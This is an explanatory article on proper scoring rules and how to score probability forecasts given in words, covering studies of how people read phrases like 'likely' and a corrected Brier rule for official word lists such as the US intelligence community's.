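# Scoring forecasts stated in words: honest incentives when listeners read the words differently

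## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and what changes when the forecast is a word?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by taking the stated probability and the actual outcome and returning a number. A weather service can use one to compare its forecasters, and an investor can use one to set an analyst's pay. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

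The idea comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that grading systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that would remove this incentive. John McCarthy stated the general condition for such a score in 1956, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Today the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with Brier's score, and another, Metaculus, uses a logarithmic score.

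Mitchell and Ferro, who study forecasts given as ranges, remark that earlier research on checking probability forecasts took each forecast to be one precise number. A forecast such as "it will probably rain" contains no number, so someone has to supply one before any formula can apply.

### One rain forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is p = 0.7 and announces a number r. The Brier score is the squared gap between r and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. It is a loss, so lower is better. Announcing r = 0.7 gives a score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

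To find the best announcement, weight the two possible losses by the forecaster's own belief:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term reflects how uncertain the weather is and does not contain r, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The first term is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. In the example, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 exaggeration.

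The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so the log score is strictly proper too. The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. A Brier loss cannot exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1 gets a log score of minus infinity if the day is dry. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

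Absolute error looks just as reasonable and fails. It is the plain gap between r and the outcome, without the square, and its expected value is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

This expected loss is a straight line in r, so it is lowest at an endpoint. If p is above one half, the line slopes down and the best announcement is 1; if p is below one half, the best announcement is 0. At exactly one half, every announcement does equally well. The forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.42 from honesty and only 0.30 from claiming certainty. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that once forecasters respond this way, the score only counts wrong yes-or-no calls and doesn't distinguish a belief of 51% from one of 99%.

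In Neyman's three-outcome example, a friend believes tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and is paid the probability she gave to whatever happens. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports her beliefs and 0.70 if she says sun is certain. This is hedging in the technical sense used in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), because she improves her expected score by reporting something other than her belief. The term covers exaggeration as well as caution.

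### What the proof assumes

The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example where this matters. An analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success, and an investor pays the analyst 100 minus 100 times the Brier loss. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 earns 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5, and the investor will learn nothing about the analyst's belief.

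The forecast must also not affect the event it predicts. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which is about paying advisers for written advice, explicitly assumes that the adviser's report does not change the probability of the outcome used to score it. A flood warning violates this assumption if it leads a town to raise its barriers, which makes a flood less likely.

An honest forecast also isn't necessarily an informed one. Someone who has done no research and believes the probability is 50% should report 50%. Liu and Saona point out that a proper rule may still reward forecasters too little to make the research worthwhile.

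Honesty is also different from calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, uses the example of a forecaster who is well calibrated because it rains on 60% of the days given a 0.6 chance of rain, on 30% of the days given 0.3, and so on. A sincere forecaster can be badly calibrated, simply by being overconfident. And a calibrated forecaster can be nearly useless. Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. Anyone who had said 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.42. The real forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice what the formula above would give.)

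### Measuring forecasts and rewarding them

People use scores to measure existing forecasts and to give forecasters a reason to report well next time. Properness matters differently for these two purposes.

Yates writes that properness is "not necessary" for a rule that only assesses how well a collection of forecasts matched events. Those forecasts have already been made, so the choice of formula can't influence them. For example, a historian can use absolute error to measure how far a set of old predictions missed on average. Forecasters have a reason to consider which report would score best only if they know the formula in advance and care about the result.

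A ranking of forecasters needs a proper rule to identify the best-informed one, even if the forecasters didn't know they would be ranked. Waghmare and Ziegel note that a proper rule puts a forecaster who knows the true probabilities ahead of all others in the long run. Absolute error, which is not proper, can do the reverse. Over many days that each have a 70% chance of rain, a forecaster who always says 0.7 has an average loss of 0.42, while one who always says 1 has an average loss of only 0.30. Different proper rules can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Once the ranking is published regularly, forecasters will also start to adjust their forecasts to improve their place in it.

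Training a language model shows the incentives of a scoring rule clearly, because the score directly changes how the model behaves. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained on yes-or-no questions about news events, with one of five strictly proper scores as the reward. In theory, honest reporting earns the best expected score under all five. The trained forecasters still differed, because limited training does not reach the theoretical optimum and each score changes a model differently along the way.

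### From belief to score when the forecast is a word

People still forecast in words, partly because they seldom have an exact probability in mind and words let them give an approximate one, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) observes. Words are also convenient. An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief argues that "likely" often works better than a percentage, and that much of the best analysis reaches its customer in a quick email or phone call. But listeners tend to prefer numbers, so someone has to translate. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen named this conflict between speakers' and listeners' preferences the "communication mode preference paradox," a term cited in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019).

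The formula can use a numerical forecast directly, but someone must first turn a word into a number. The forecaster chooses a word to express a belief. A listener, or whoever keeps the score, then takes the word to mean some number, which is that person's reading of it. The formula compares this reading with the outcome.

Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how the CIA had trouble both putting a belief into a phrase and getting the belief back out of it. In 1951 the agency's Office of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35, but the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff had read the phrase as meaning odds "very considerably lower". Kent then found that the colleagues who had agreed on the wording had meant quite different odds by it.

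The theorem about proper scores covers only the last step, from reading to score. Expected Brier loss is still (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when r equals p, but r is now the listener's reading, and the forecaster chooses only the word. If a forecaster says that rain is "likely" and it rains, the Brier loss is 0.16 for a listener who reads the word as 0.60 and about 0.02 for one who reads it as 0.85, even though the forecaster's belief is the same. These readings are the 10th and 90th percentiles for "likely" among the 5,174 people whose answers Thimons (2026) tabulated in *Tidy Tuesday*.

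Formal proposals for scoring text have to assume some mapping from words to forecasts. *Beyond Self-Resolution* explicitly defines a function that turns each piece of advice into a forecast, then applies a strictly proper score to that forecast. The honesty result therefore holds for the advice only to the extent that the function's forecast matches what the advice means.

### Three things "honest" can mean

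An honest forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 0.7 reports 0.7. When the forecast is a word, there are at least three standards of honesty, and a forecaster can meet one while failing another.

The first is consistency with the speaker's own habits. Someone who always says "perhaps" when they are 80% sure is using the word oddly, but anyone who knows the habit can recover the 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 language models against this standard. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by sampling further answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. Then they averaged that confidence over all the sentences where the model used a given phrase. The averages were fairly reliable within one set of questions and less reliable across different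 sets. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the typical gap between a phrase's average and the model's confidence when using it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The models did not use the phrases consistently enough to be honest even in this weak sense.

A forecaster can instead follow a published word list that gives a range of probabilities for each permitted term. The best-known American list is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive defines "unlikely" as 20–45% and "likely" as 55–80%, even if the analyst uses those words differently in everyday speech.

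Under the third standard, a word is honest if it leaves the listener with the probability the speaker holds. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines calibration this way, using the forecasts that readers form after reading a text rather than any number in the text. The American directive contains this standard as well as its word list. It states that the message a customer receives should be the one the analyst meant to send, apparently on the assumption that the word list will ensure this.

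The word that officially matches a forecaster's belief may not convey that belief to listeners. Suppose an analyst who trained in Britain now writes for an American agency and believes that an event has a 40% chance. By habit the analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which officially means 40–50% in Britain, as Adam Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The American list requires "unlikely". In Kucharski's online quiz, the source of the figures that Thimons tabulated, respondents on average read "realistic possibility" as 57% and "unlikely" as 19%. The phrase they read as 40% was "might happen", which is not on the American list.

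The quiz-takers were mostly educated native English speakers who saw the phrases without context, so the exact figures would differ for another audience. Even for "might happen", the 40% is an average over people who disagreed widely. Still, the gaps are large enough to affect a score. If a listener takes each phrase at its average reading, "realistic possibility" adds about 0.03 to the analyst's expected Brier loss and "unlikely" adds about 0.04, while "might happen" adds nothing.

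Speakers cannot rely on their own understanding of a phrase to know how listeners will read it. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) cites evidence that people read a phrase somewhat differently, and more loosely, when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves.

Under a proper score, the best of the three words for the analyst depends on where the scorer gets the number for each word. If the scorer asks typical listeners, the analyst does best with "might happen". If the scorer uses the middle of each range on the American list, the analyst does best with "unlikely". If the scorer has learned from this analyst's past reports to read "realistic possibility" as 40%, the analyst has no reason to change.

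## How differently do people read the same probability word?

When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on "serious possibility" what odds they had meant, the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. No one attacked Yugoslavia in 1951, so the phrase's Brier loss is 0.04 under the lowest reading and 0.64 under the highest.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave a percentage, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Likely" met that standard, with 83% of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, 70%. "Possibly" did not, with 53%, and neither did "serious possibility", with 49% and two separate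 peaks in the answers. Policy officers, who read the estimates, also tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

Wark used a generous standard for agreement, counting two readers as agreeing even if one took "likely" to mean 60% and the other took it to mean 80%.

NATO intelligence analysts later ran a smaller experiment with 23 officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general. The officers read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and gave a percentage for each. Most gave similar percentages for "better than even", but their answers for many other phrases varied widely. The officers knew the chart of odds that Kent had proposed in 1964, but their answers did not follow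 it. The topic may have caused some of the disagreement, because an officer who already expected an invasion could have given every phrase a higher percentage.

### A quiz with 5,174 people

The largest open set of readings comes from Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, which published the full results of the quiz, over 150,000 judgements, in 2026. Each person gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, in random order, and also chose the phrase that conveyed the higher probability in each of ten pairs.

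The table shows the mean reading and the spread (standard deviation) for some of the phrases, as Thimons calculated them. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the readings. Thimons kept every answer, whereas Kucharski's own analysis drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, to limit the effect of slips such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

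| Phrase | Mean reading (%) | Spread (points) | 10th to 90th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1–10 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| About even | 50.0 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| Better than even | 58.1 | 6.8 | 51–65 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 10.9 | 75–95 |
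| Almost certain | 94.0 | 5.8 | 90–99 |

"Realistic possibility" and "better than even" would look interchangeable if we compared only their means, which are almost the same, but the spread for "realistic possibility" is three times as large. "Unlikely" and "likely" are also not symmetric around an even chance, since the mean for "unlikely" is 31 points below it and the mean for "likely" is only about 23 points above.

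The average reading of "likely" has hardly changed in sixty years. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean of 0.72 from a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, almost exactly the quiz's figure. People also disagreed about the word decades ago. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, also listed there, the middle half of the readings ran from 0.55 to 0.85. The average can still vary somewhat between audiences. YouGov's *How likely is likely?* reports that Britons put the word at 6.65 out of 10, about six percentage points below the mean for Kucharski's well-educated volunteers.

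Knowing a reader's country or age would not help a forecaster much, because most of the disagreement is between demographically similar people. Kucharski estimated that, other things being equal, Americans gave numbers 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and people aged 55 to 64 gave numbers 0.97 times as high as people aged 35 to 44.

More than half of the answers were multiples of 10, and one in five people rounded every number they gave. A person who answers "70" may mean only "roughly 70".

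### Vagueness within one person

The spread in the table measures disagreement between people. It would be large if everyone had an exact number in mind for "likely" but the numbers differed, and zero if everyone had the same vague range in mind and gave its middle when asked. Psychologists measure how vague a phrase is to a particular person with a membership function. The function gives each probability a value from 0, if the phrase does not describe it at all for that person, to 1, if the phrase describes it perfectly.

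Wallsten and colleagues, who introduced the method for probability phrases in 1986, asked people how well a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described various numerical probabilities. The answers give the word's membership function. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared two ways of obtaining them. People rate how well a phrase fits in the direct method and make graded comparisons between pairs in the indirect one. The comparison matters because a function that looked sharp under one method and blurry under the other would reflect the questionnaire more than the word.

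Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, took a shortcut by asking people for only the lowest, best and highest probability that a phrase could mean, and drawing a triangle through the answers. For example, if someone says that "likely" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, with 70% as the best estimate, membership is 1 at 70%, falls to 0.5 at 62.5% and reaches 0 at 55%. Averaging the triangles gives a membership function for the whole group.

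A membership function is not a probability distribution. A value of 0.5 at 62.5% does not mean there is an even chance that the speaker had 62.5% in mind, and the values need not add up to 1. Anyone who wants to score the word still has to decide how to convert the function into a forecast.

Most phrases cover a wide range of probabilities even for a single person. In an experiment in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), the lowest and highest probabilities that people would accept for a phrase were 32 percentage points apart on average. This vagueness doesn't seem to come from the choice of method. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) measured 18 expressions by asking for the best single number for each expression, the range of numbers that fitted it, and the expressions that fitted each number. The three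 methods gave highly consistent results.

The people who took Kucharski's quiz both rated phrases and compared them, so their choices can also be checked against their ratings. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's Claude model produced without human steering, found that the two matched 99% of the time when a person had rated the phrases more than 40 points apart. When the ratings were within 5 points, they matched only 73% of the time. This is what one would expect if people pick a number from a range each time rather than recall a fixed value.

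### What moves a reading

The same listener can read the same word differently in different contexts. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that context changes weather forecasters' readings as much as other people's, even though forecasters are trained to link particular phrases to particular numbers.

One influence is the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. Someone who hears that snow is "likely" in the mountains may take the word to mean a higher number in January than in October. The reading is then partly the listener's own forecast, so a score based on it measures both people's forecasts. Prior opinions can have a similar effect. David Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about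 climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no correlation between political orientation and best estimates for sentences from intelligence reports, although they did not ask about views on foreign policy.

The severity of the event also matters. People can read the same word differently when it describes the chance of an infection than when it describes the chance of a death. Severity is hard to separate from the base rate, since severe outcomes are often rare. Mandel and Irwin told some participants that half of a group of 1,000 civilians would survive and others that half would die, and found no detectable difference in how the two groups read the probability words. The number of lives at stake was the same in both versions, so the study tested the effect of wording rather than severity.

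Phrases also differ in whether they draw attention to an event happening or to its not happening. Teigen (2025) calls this "directionality" and illustrates it with a lottery. Most people answered "$1000" when completing a sentence about what it was possible to win, and then gave the same answer for what it was "almost impossible" to win, although only the first phrase encourages a person to buy a ticket.

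A phrase's directionality can affect people's decisions even when it doesn't change the probability they assign to the phrase. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so a Brier score calculated from those numbers would be the same for both.

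Negative phrases may also produce more disagreement. In Wintle and colleagues' own data, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". In Kucharski's quiz, which gave no context, the difference was much smaller (11.3 against 10.3).

### Printing numbers beside the words

One remedy is to define the words for readers. Budescu and colleagues tested this in 2009 with sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Some participants got no guidance, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of what each term meant. These estimates agreed best with the official meanings when the numbers were in the sentence. That format also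 produced better agreement in later studies, including one covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

A table helps little partly because people rarely open it. Participants in one of the group's online surveys clicked on the link only one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. They read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and estimated what the writers had meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click to open the official word list, a third could hover over a phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

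The main measure was the overlap between the participant's range and the official one, calculated as the width they share divided by the total width they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the clickable list, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people given the list or the hover text used it even once. Among those who did, the overlap was still only 44% with the list and 49% with the hover text.

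Brackets also raised the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range from 59% to 82%. But even with the numbers in front of them, people read "likely" as higher, and "unlikely" as lower, than the official ranges suggest.

None of these studies showed readers the numbers without the words. Mandel and Irwin added that condition in their experiment with 1,202 Americans and Canadians. Each participant first saw NATO's word list, either with its numeric ranges (60–90% for "likely", 10–40% for "unlikely") or without them, and then read a single forecast. Among those who saw the ranges, the average overlap with NATO's range was 40% for words alone, 72% for words with numbers and 75% for numbers alone. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so adding the word to the numbers did not measurably improve agreement.

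These percentages are not directly comparable with Wintle and colleagues' main results, because Mandel and Irwin counted the share of a reader's range that lay inside the official one. A reader who took "even chance" to mean 45–55% was not marked down for giving a narrower range than NATO's 40–60%. The simpler measure, whether the best estimate falls inside the official range, gives 40% for words alone and 69% for each of the other two formats. In those two formats, about three in ten people chose a best estimate outside the range printed in the sentence they had just read.

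Among readers who saw only words, 37% gave a best estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers. About 11% gave 50% as their best estimate and as both the lowest and highest possible meaning. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people may not translate such words into numbers at all. The scenario may have encouraged answers near 50%, since the forecast was about whether "half" of the civilians would live or die, but readers gave far fewer such answers when the same sentence included a numerical range.

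Printing a range did not make individual readers more precise. The gap between their lowest and highest estimates was about the same in all three formats, which is unsurprising because the printed ranges were 30 points wide. Budescu and colleagues did find that printing numbers narrowed readers' ranges, but some of the IPCC's printed ranges are much narrower than that.

Adding a probability word to a number can make people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks far more when they read a word such as "common" together with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone.

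### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Although printed numbers help this much and listeners prefer them, several studies have found that speakers, on average, prefer words. Professionals also rely heavily on words. In a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used verbal expressions.

Mandel and Irwin suggest that forecasters use words partly for convenience and partly because they believe their audience can't handle numbers. Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that forecasters may also prefer words because they make it harder to check whether a forecast was accurate. A forecaster with that motive has good reason to resist being scored. Some of Kent's colleagues objected instead that fixed definitions gave language "a bogus precision".

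This resistance can fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where Barnes promoted putting numbers beside the words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts disliked the numbers at first, especially percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them scientifically. Barnes reported that the analysts got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the analysts' judgements.

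## Can forecasts made from an official word list be scored properly?

Scoring a word is easiest when the forecaster and the scorer accept the same word list, because nobody has to find out how a listener reads the word. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the American list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven probability ranges.

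| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive discourages mixing the two sets, and a report that mixes them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. The ranges meet without overlapping, so almost every belief has exactly one correct row. Beliefs below 1% or above 99% have no row, but extending the end ranges to 0% and 100% fixes that.

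An honest forecaster picks the term whose probability range contains their belief. A scoring rule is interval-proper if this choice always gets the best expected score.

### Scoring the middle of the range

The obvious method is to replace each term with the midpoint of its range and apply the Brier score. "Unlikely" becomes 0.325 and "roughly even chance" becomes 0.50.

Suppose an analyst believes that an event has a 43% chance, which makes "unlikely" the honest term. That term brings a loss of 0.456 if the event happens and 0.106 if it does not, so the analyst's expected loss is 0.256. "Roughly even chance" brings a loss of 0.250 either way, so the analyst expects to do better by using the wrong term.

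When each term is scored as the midpoint of its official range, forecasters do best by choosing the term whose midpoint is nearest their belief, because expected Brier loss grows with the squared distance between the belief and the number scored. For neighboring terms with midpoints of 32.5% and 50%, the best choice changes at 41.25%, but the official boundary is at 45%. Anyone whose belief falls between 41.25% and 45% therefore has a reason to misreport it by choosing the higher term.

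Mitchell and Ferro (2017), in *Proper scoring rules for interval probabilistic forecasts*, prove that the midpoint Brier score is interval-proper if and only if all the ranges are equally wide. When two neighboring ranges differ in width, the best-scoring word changes inside the wider range, at a distance from the official boundary equal to a quarter of the difference in widths. At the 45% boundary, the widths are 25 and 10 points, so the change happens 3.75 points into the wider range.

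No two neighboring ranges on the American list have the same width, so midpoint scoring puts all six boundaries in the wrong place. "Roughly even chance" becomes the best report for beliefs from 41.25% to 58.75%, and "almost certain" becomes the best report from 92.5% upward. This encourages some forecasters to understate their confidence and others to overstate it. Forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs across 17.5 points of the 100-point scale, but the gain is small. Misreporting a belief of 43% improves the expected score by 0.006, and the gain never exceeds about 0.013.

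Picking numbers other than the midpoints doesn't help. The plain Brier score works only if each boundary lies halfway between the numbers for the terms on either side of it. The 5% boundary then requires a number above 5% for "very unlikely", so the 20% boundary requires one below 35% for "unlikely", and so the 45% boundary requires one above 55% for "roughly even chance". The 55% boundary then requires a number below 55% for "likely", which would make "likely" less probable than "roughly even chance".

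Equal widths also fix the incentive only for the Brier score. Suppose a list has ten ranges, each 10 percentage points wide, and the log score is applied to their midpoints. A forecaster who believes 9.5% can then expect a slightly better score from choosing 10–20% than 0–10%, because the log score's penalty for a low number is so heavy when the event happens.

### A bet at every boundary

The scoring rule has to change, and Mitchell and Ferro derive the form it must take. Others had already proved more general and abstract versions of the result, but the argument is short for an event that either happens or doesn't.

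Number the terms from the bottom of the list, and let aₖ be the boundary between term k and the next one up. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each term has two fixed losses, one for each outcome, so its expected loss is a straight line in the forecaster's belief. Honest reporting requires term k to be the better choice just below aₖ and the next term to be the better choice just above it. The two lines must therefore cross exactly at aₖ, which forces the losses to satisfy

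sₖ(x) − sₖ₊₁(x) = cₖ(x − aₖ)

for some positive number cₖ.

In this equation, moving up one term is a bet that reduces the loss by cₖ(1 − aₖ) if the event happens and increases it by cₖaₖ if it does not. The odds are fair if the forecaster's probability is exactly aₖ and favorable only if it is higher. A forecaster who starts at "almost no chance" and accepts every favorable bet will therefore stop at the term whose range contains their probability.

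Adding up the bets gives the general form of a strictly interval-proper rule:

sₖ(x) = f(x) − [c₁(x − a₁) + … + cₖ₋₁(x − aₖ₋₁)].

The rule's designer can choose the stakes c and the lowest term's two losses, f(0) and f(1), but not the odds, which the word list fixes.

To get a rule that resembles the Brier score, Mitchell and Ferro choose the stakes so that the rule approaches the ordinary Brier score as the ranges become very narrow. If m is the midpoint of a range and w is its width, the result is

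(m − x)² − w²/4,

apart from a constant that is the same for every term and so affects no one's choice.

A forecaster whose belief lies at the edge of a range is w/2 from its midpoint, so replacing the belief with the midpoint raises their expected penalty by the square of that distance, w²/4. The subtraction cancels exactly this increase. At a boundary between two terms, rounding therefore adds nothing to the forecaster's expected penalty whichever term they choose, and they have no reason to prefer the narrower range.

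If a and b are the lower and upper ends of the range, the corrected loss simplifies to (x − a)(x − b). Its expected value for a forecaster with belief p is

p(1 − p) + (p − a)(p − b).

The first part is the same uncertainty term as in the ordinary Brier score. The second part is negative if p is inside the range, zero if p is at either end, and positive if p is outside. The honest word, whose range contains p, therefore has the best expected score.

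An analyst who believes the probability is 43% now has an expected loss of 0.2405 for saying "unlikely" and 0.2475 for saying "roughly even chance", so the honest term, "unlikely", has the lower expected loss. The table compares the two rules on the whole American list, with the end ranges stretched.

| Term | Official range (%) | Beliefs for which midpoint scoring favors the term (%) | Corrected loss if the event happens | Corrected loss if it does not |
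|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 0–5 | 0–7.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | 7.5–22.5 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | 22.5–41.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | 41.25–58.75 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Likely | 55–80 | 58.75–77.5 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | 77.5–92.5 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Almost certain | 95–100 | 92.5–100 | 0 | 0.95 |

An agency could give its analysts the last two columns and never mention the formula.

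Scores from the corrected rule are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores. Someone who believes 67.5% has an expected Brier loss of 0.219 if they report that number and an expected corrected loss of 0.204 if they say "likely", and the refund accounts for the whole difference. For the same reason, the corrected rule can rank forecasters only if they use the same list.

### A test on rain forecasts

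Mitchell and Ferro also estimated how often midpoint scoring would lead a forecaster to misreport. They took numerical rain forecasts from the UK Met Office and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology and treated each number as the forecaster's true belief. Both offices use ranges of unequal width. For each forecast, the researchers found which of the office's ranges had the best expected score under midpoint scoring and checked whether that range contained the belief.

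For forecasts made 12 hours ahead, a wrong range scored best 5% of the time at Heathrow Airport and 11.5% of the time at Perth Airport. Across all sites and forecast periods, this happened roughly 0 to 15% of the time.

At Perth, the misreports made low chances of rain look lower and high chances look higher. This happened because the Australian ranges shrink from 10 points wide in the middle to 2.5 points at the ends, so the narrower of two neighboring ranges is always the more extreme one. When the researchers applied the Australian ranges to the Heathrow forecasts, the misreports showed a similar pattern.

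The misreporting hardly changed the forecasters' measured skill, which is how much better they forecast than someone who knows only how often it rains at that site. This is unsurprising, because a forecaster gains from misreporting only when their belief is close to a boundary between ranges, and then reports the range next to the correct one. Mitchell and Ferro are more concerned that the published forecasts would no longer express what the forecasters believed.

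These misreports are simulated, so they do not show that human forecasters would notice or pursue such small gains. Forecasters could gain by misreporting beliefs that cover 17.5 points of the scale on the American word list, compared with only 3.75 points on the Australian weather ranges. Perth's figure was as high as 11.5% because so many of its forecasts fell near the ends of the scale.

### Ranges that overlap

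The corrected rule needs ranges that don't overlap, but some of the IPCC's do. In *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, Lee, Calvin and colleagues define "likely" as 66–100%, "very likely" as 90–100% and "virtually certain" as 99–100%. "Unlikely" (0–33%), "very unlikely" (0–10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) mirror them, and "about as likely as not" covers 33–66%. Authors can also use "more likely than not" for anything above 50% and "extremely likely" for 95–100%.

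*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains the main definitions. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops, still cites it when explaining how authors qualify their findings.

An author who believes an event is 97% likely can truthfully choose "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" or "extremely likely", so there is no longer a single honest term for a scoring rule to favor. The corrected Brier rule makes this worse by favoring the vaguest true term, because it gives the largest refund to the widest range. The author's expected loss is 0.0285 for "extremely likely" and 0.0150 for "more likely than not".

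A scorer could require the narrowest term that fits, so that "likely" covered only 66–90%. This would stop the ranges from overlapping, but it would change what "likely" means. Wintle and colleagues point out that the IPCC intends the term to reach 100%, although this isn't intuitive to readers. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", so an author who calls a 64% chance "likely" has not clearly broken any rule, and a scorer has no exact boundary at which to set the bet.

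The overlap makes more sense if a term such as "likely" states a minimum, in this case a probability of at least about two thirds. Under the guidance, a full probability distribution or a numerical range such as 90–95% is preferable to any of the terms when there is enough information. But many IPCC findings carry only a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", which reflects the quality of the evidence and the agreement about it. The guidance warns against interpreting confidence as a probability, so a Brier score can't be used to grade those findings.

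### The cost of rounding to seven words

A list with separate ranges and a corrected rule gives forecasters a reason to choose the right term, but forecasters still can't express differences within a term's range. On the American list, beliefs of 56% and 79% are both "likely", though the odds are about 1.3 to 1 in the first case and nearly 4 to 1 in the second, which could easily lead to different decisions. Beliefs of 79% and 81% hardly differ but get different words. An analyst whose research moves her from 56% to 79% will publish the same word and get the same score as before.

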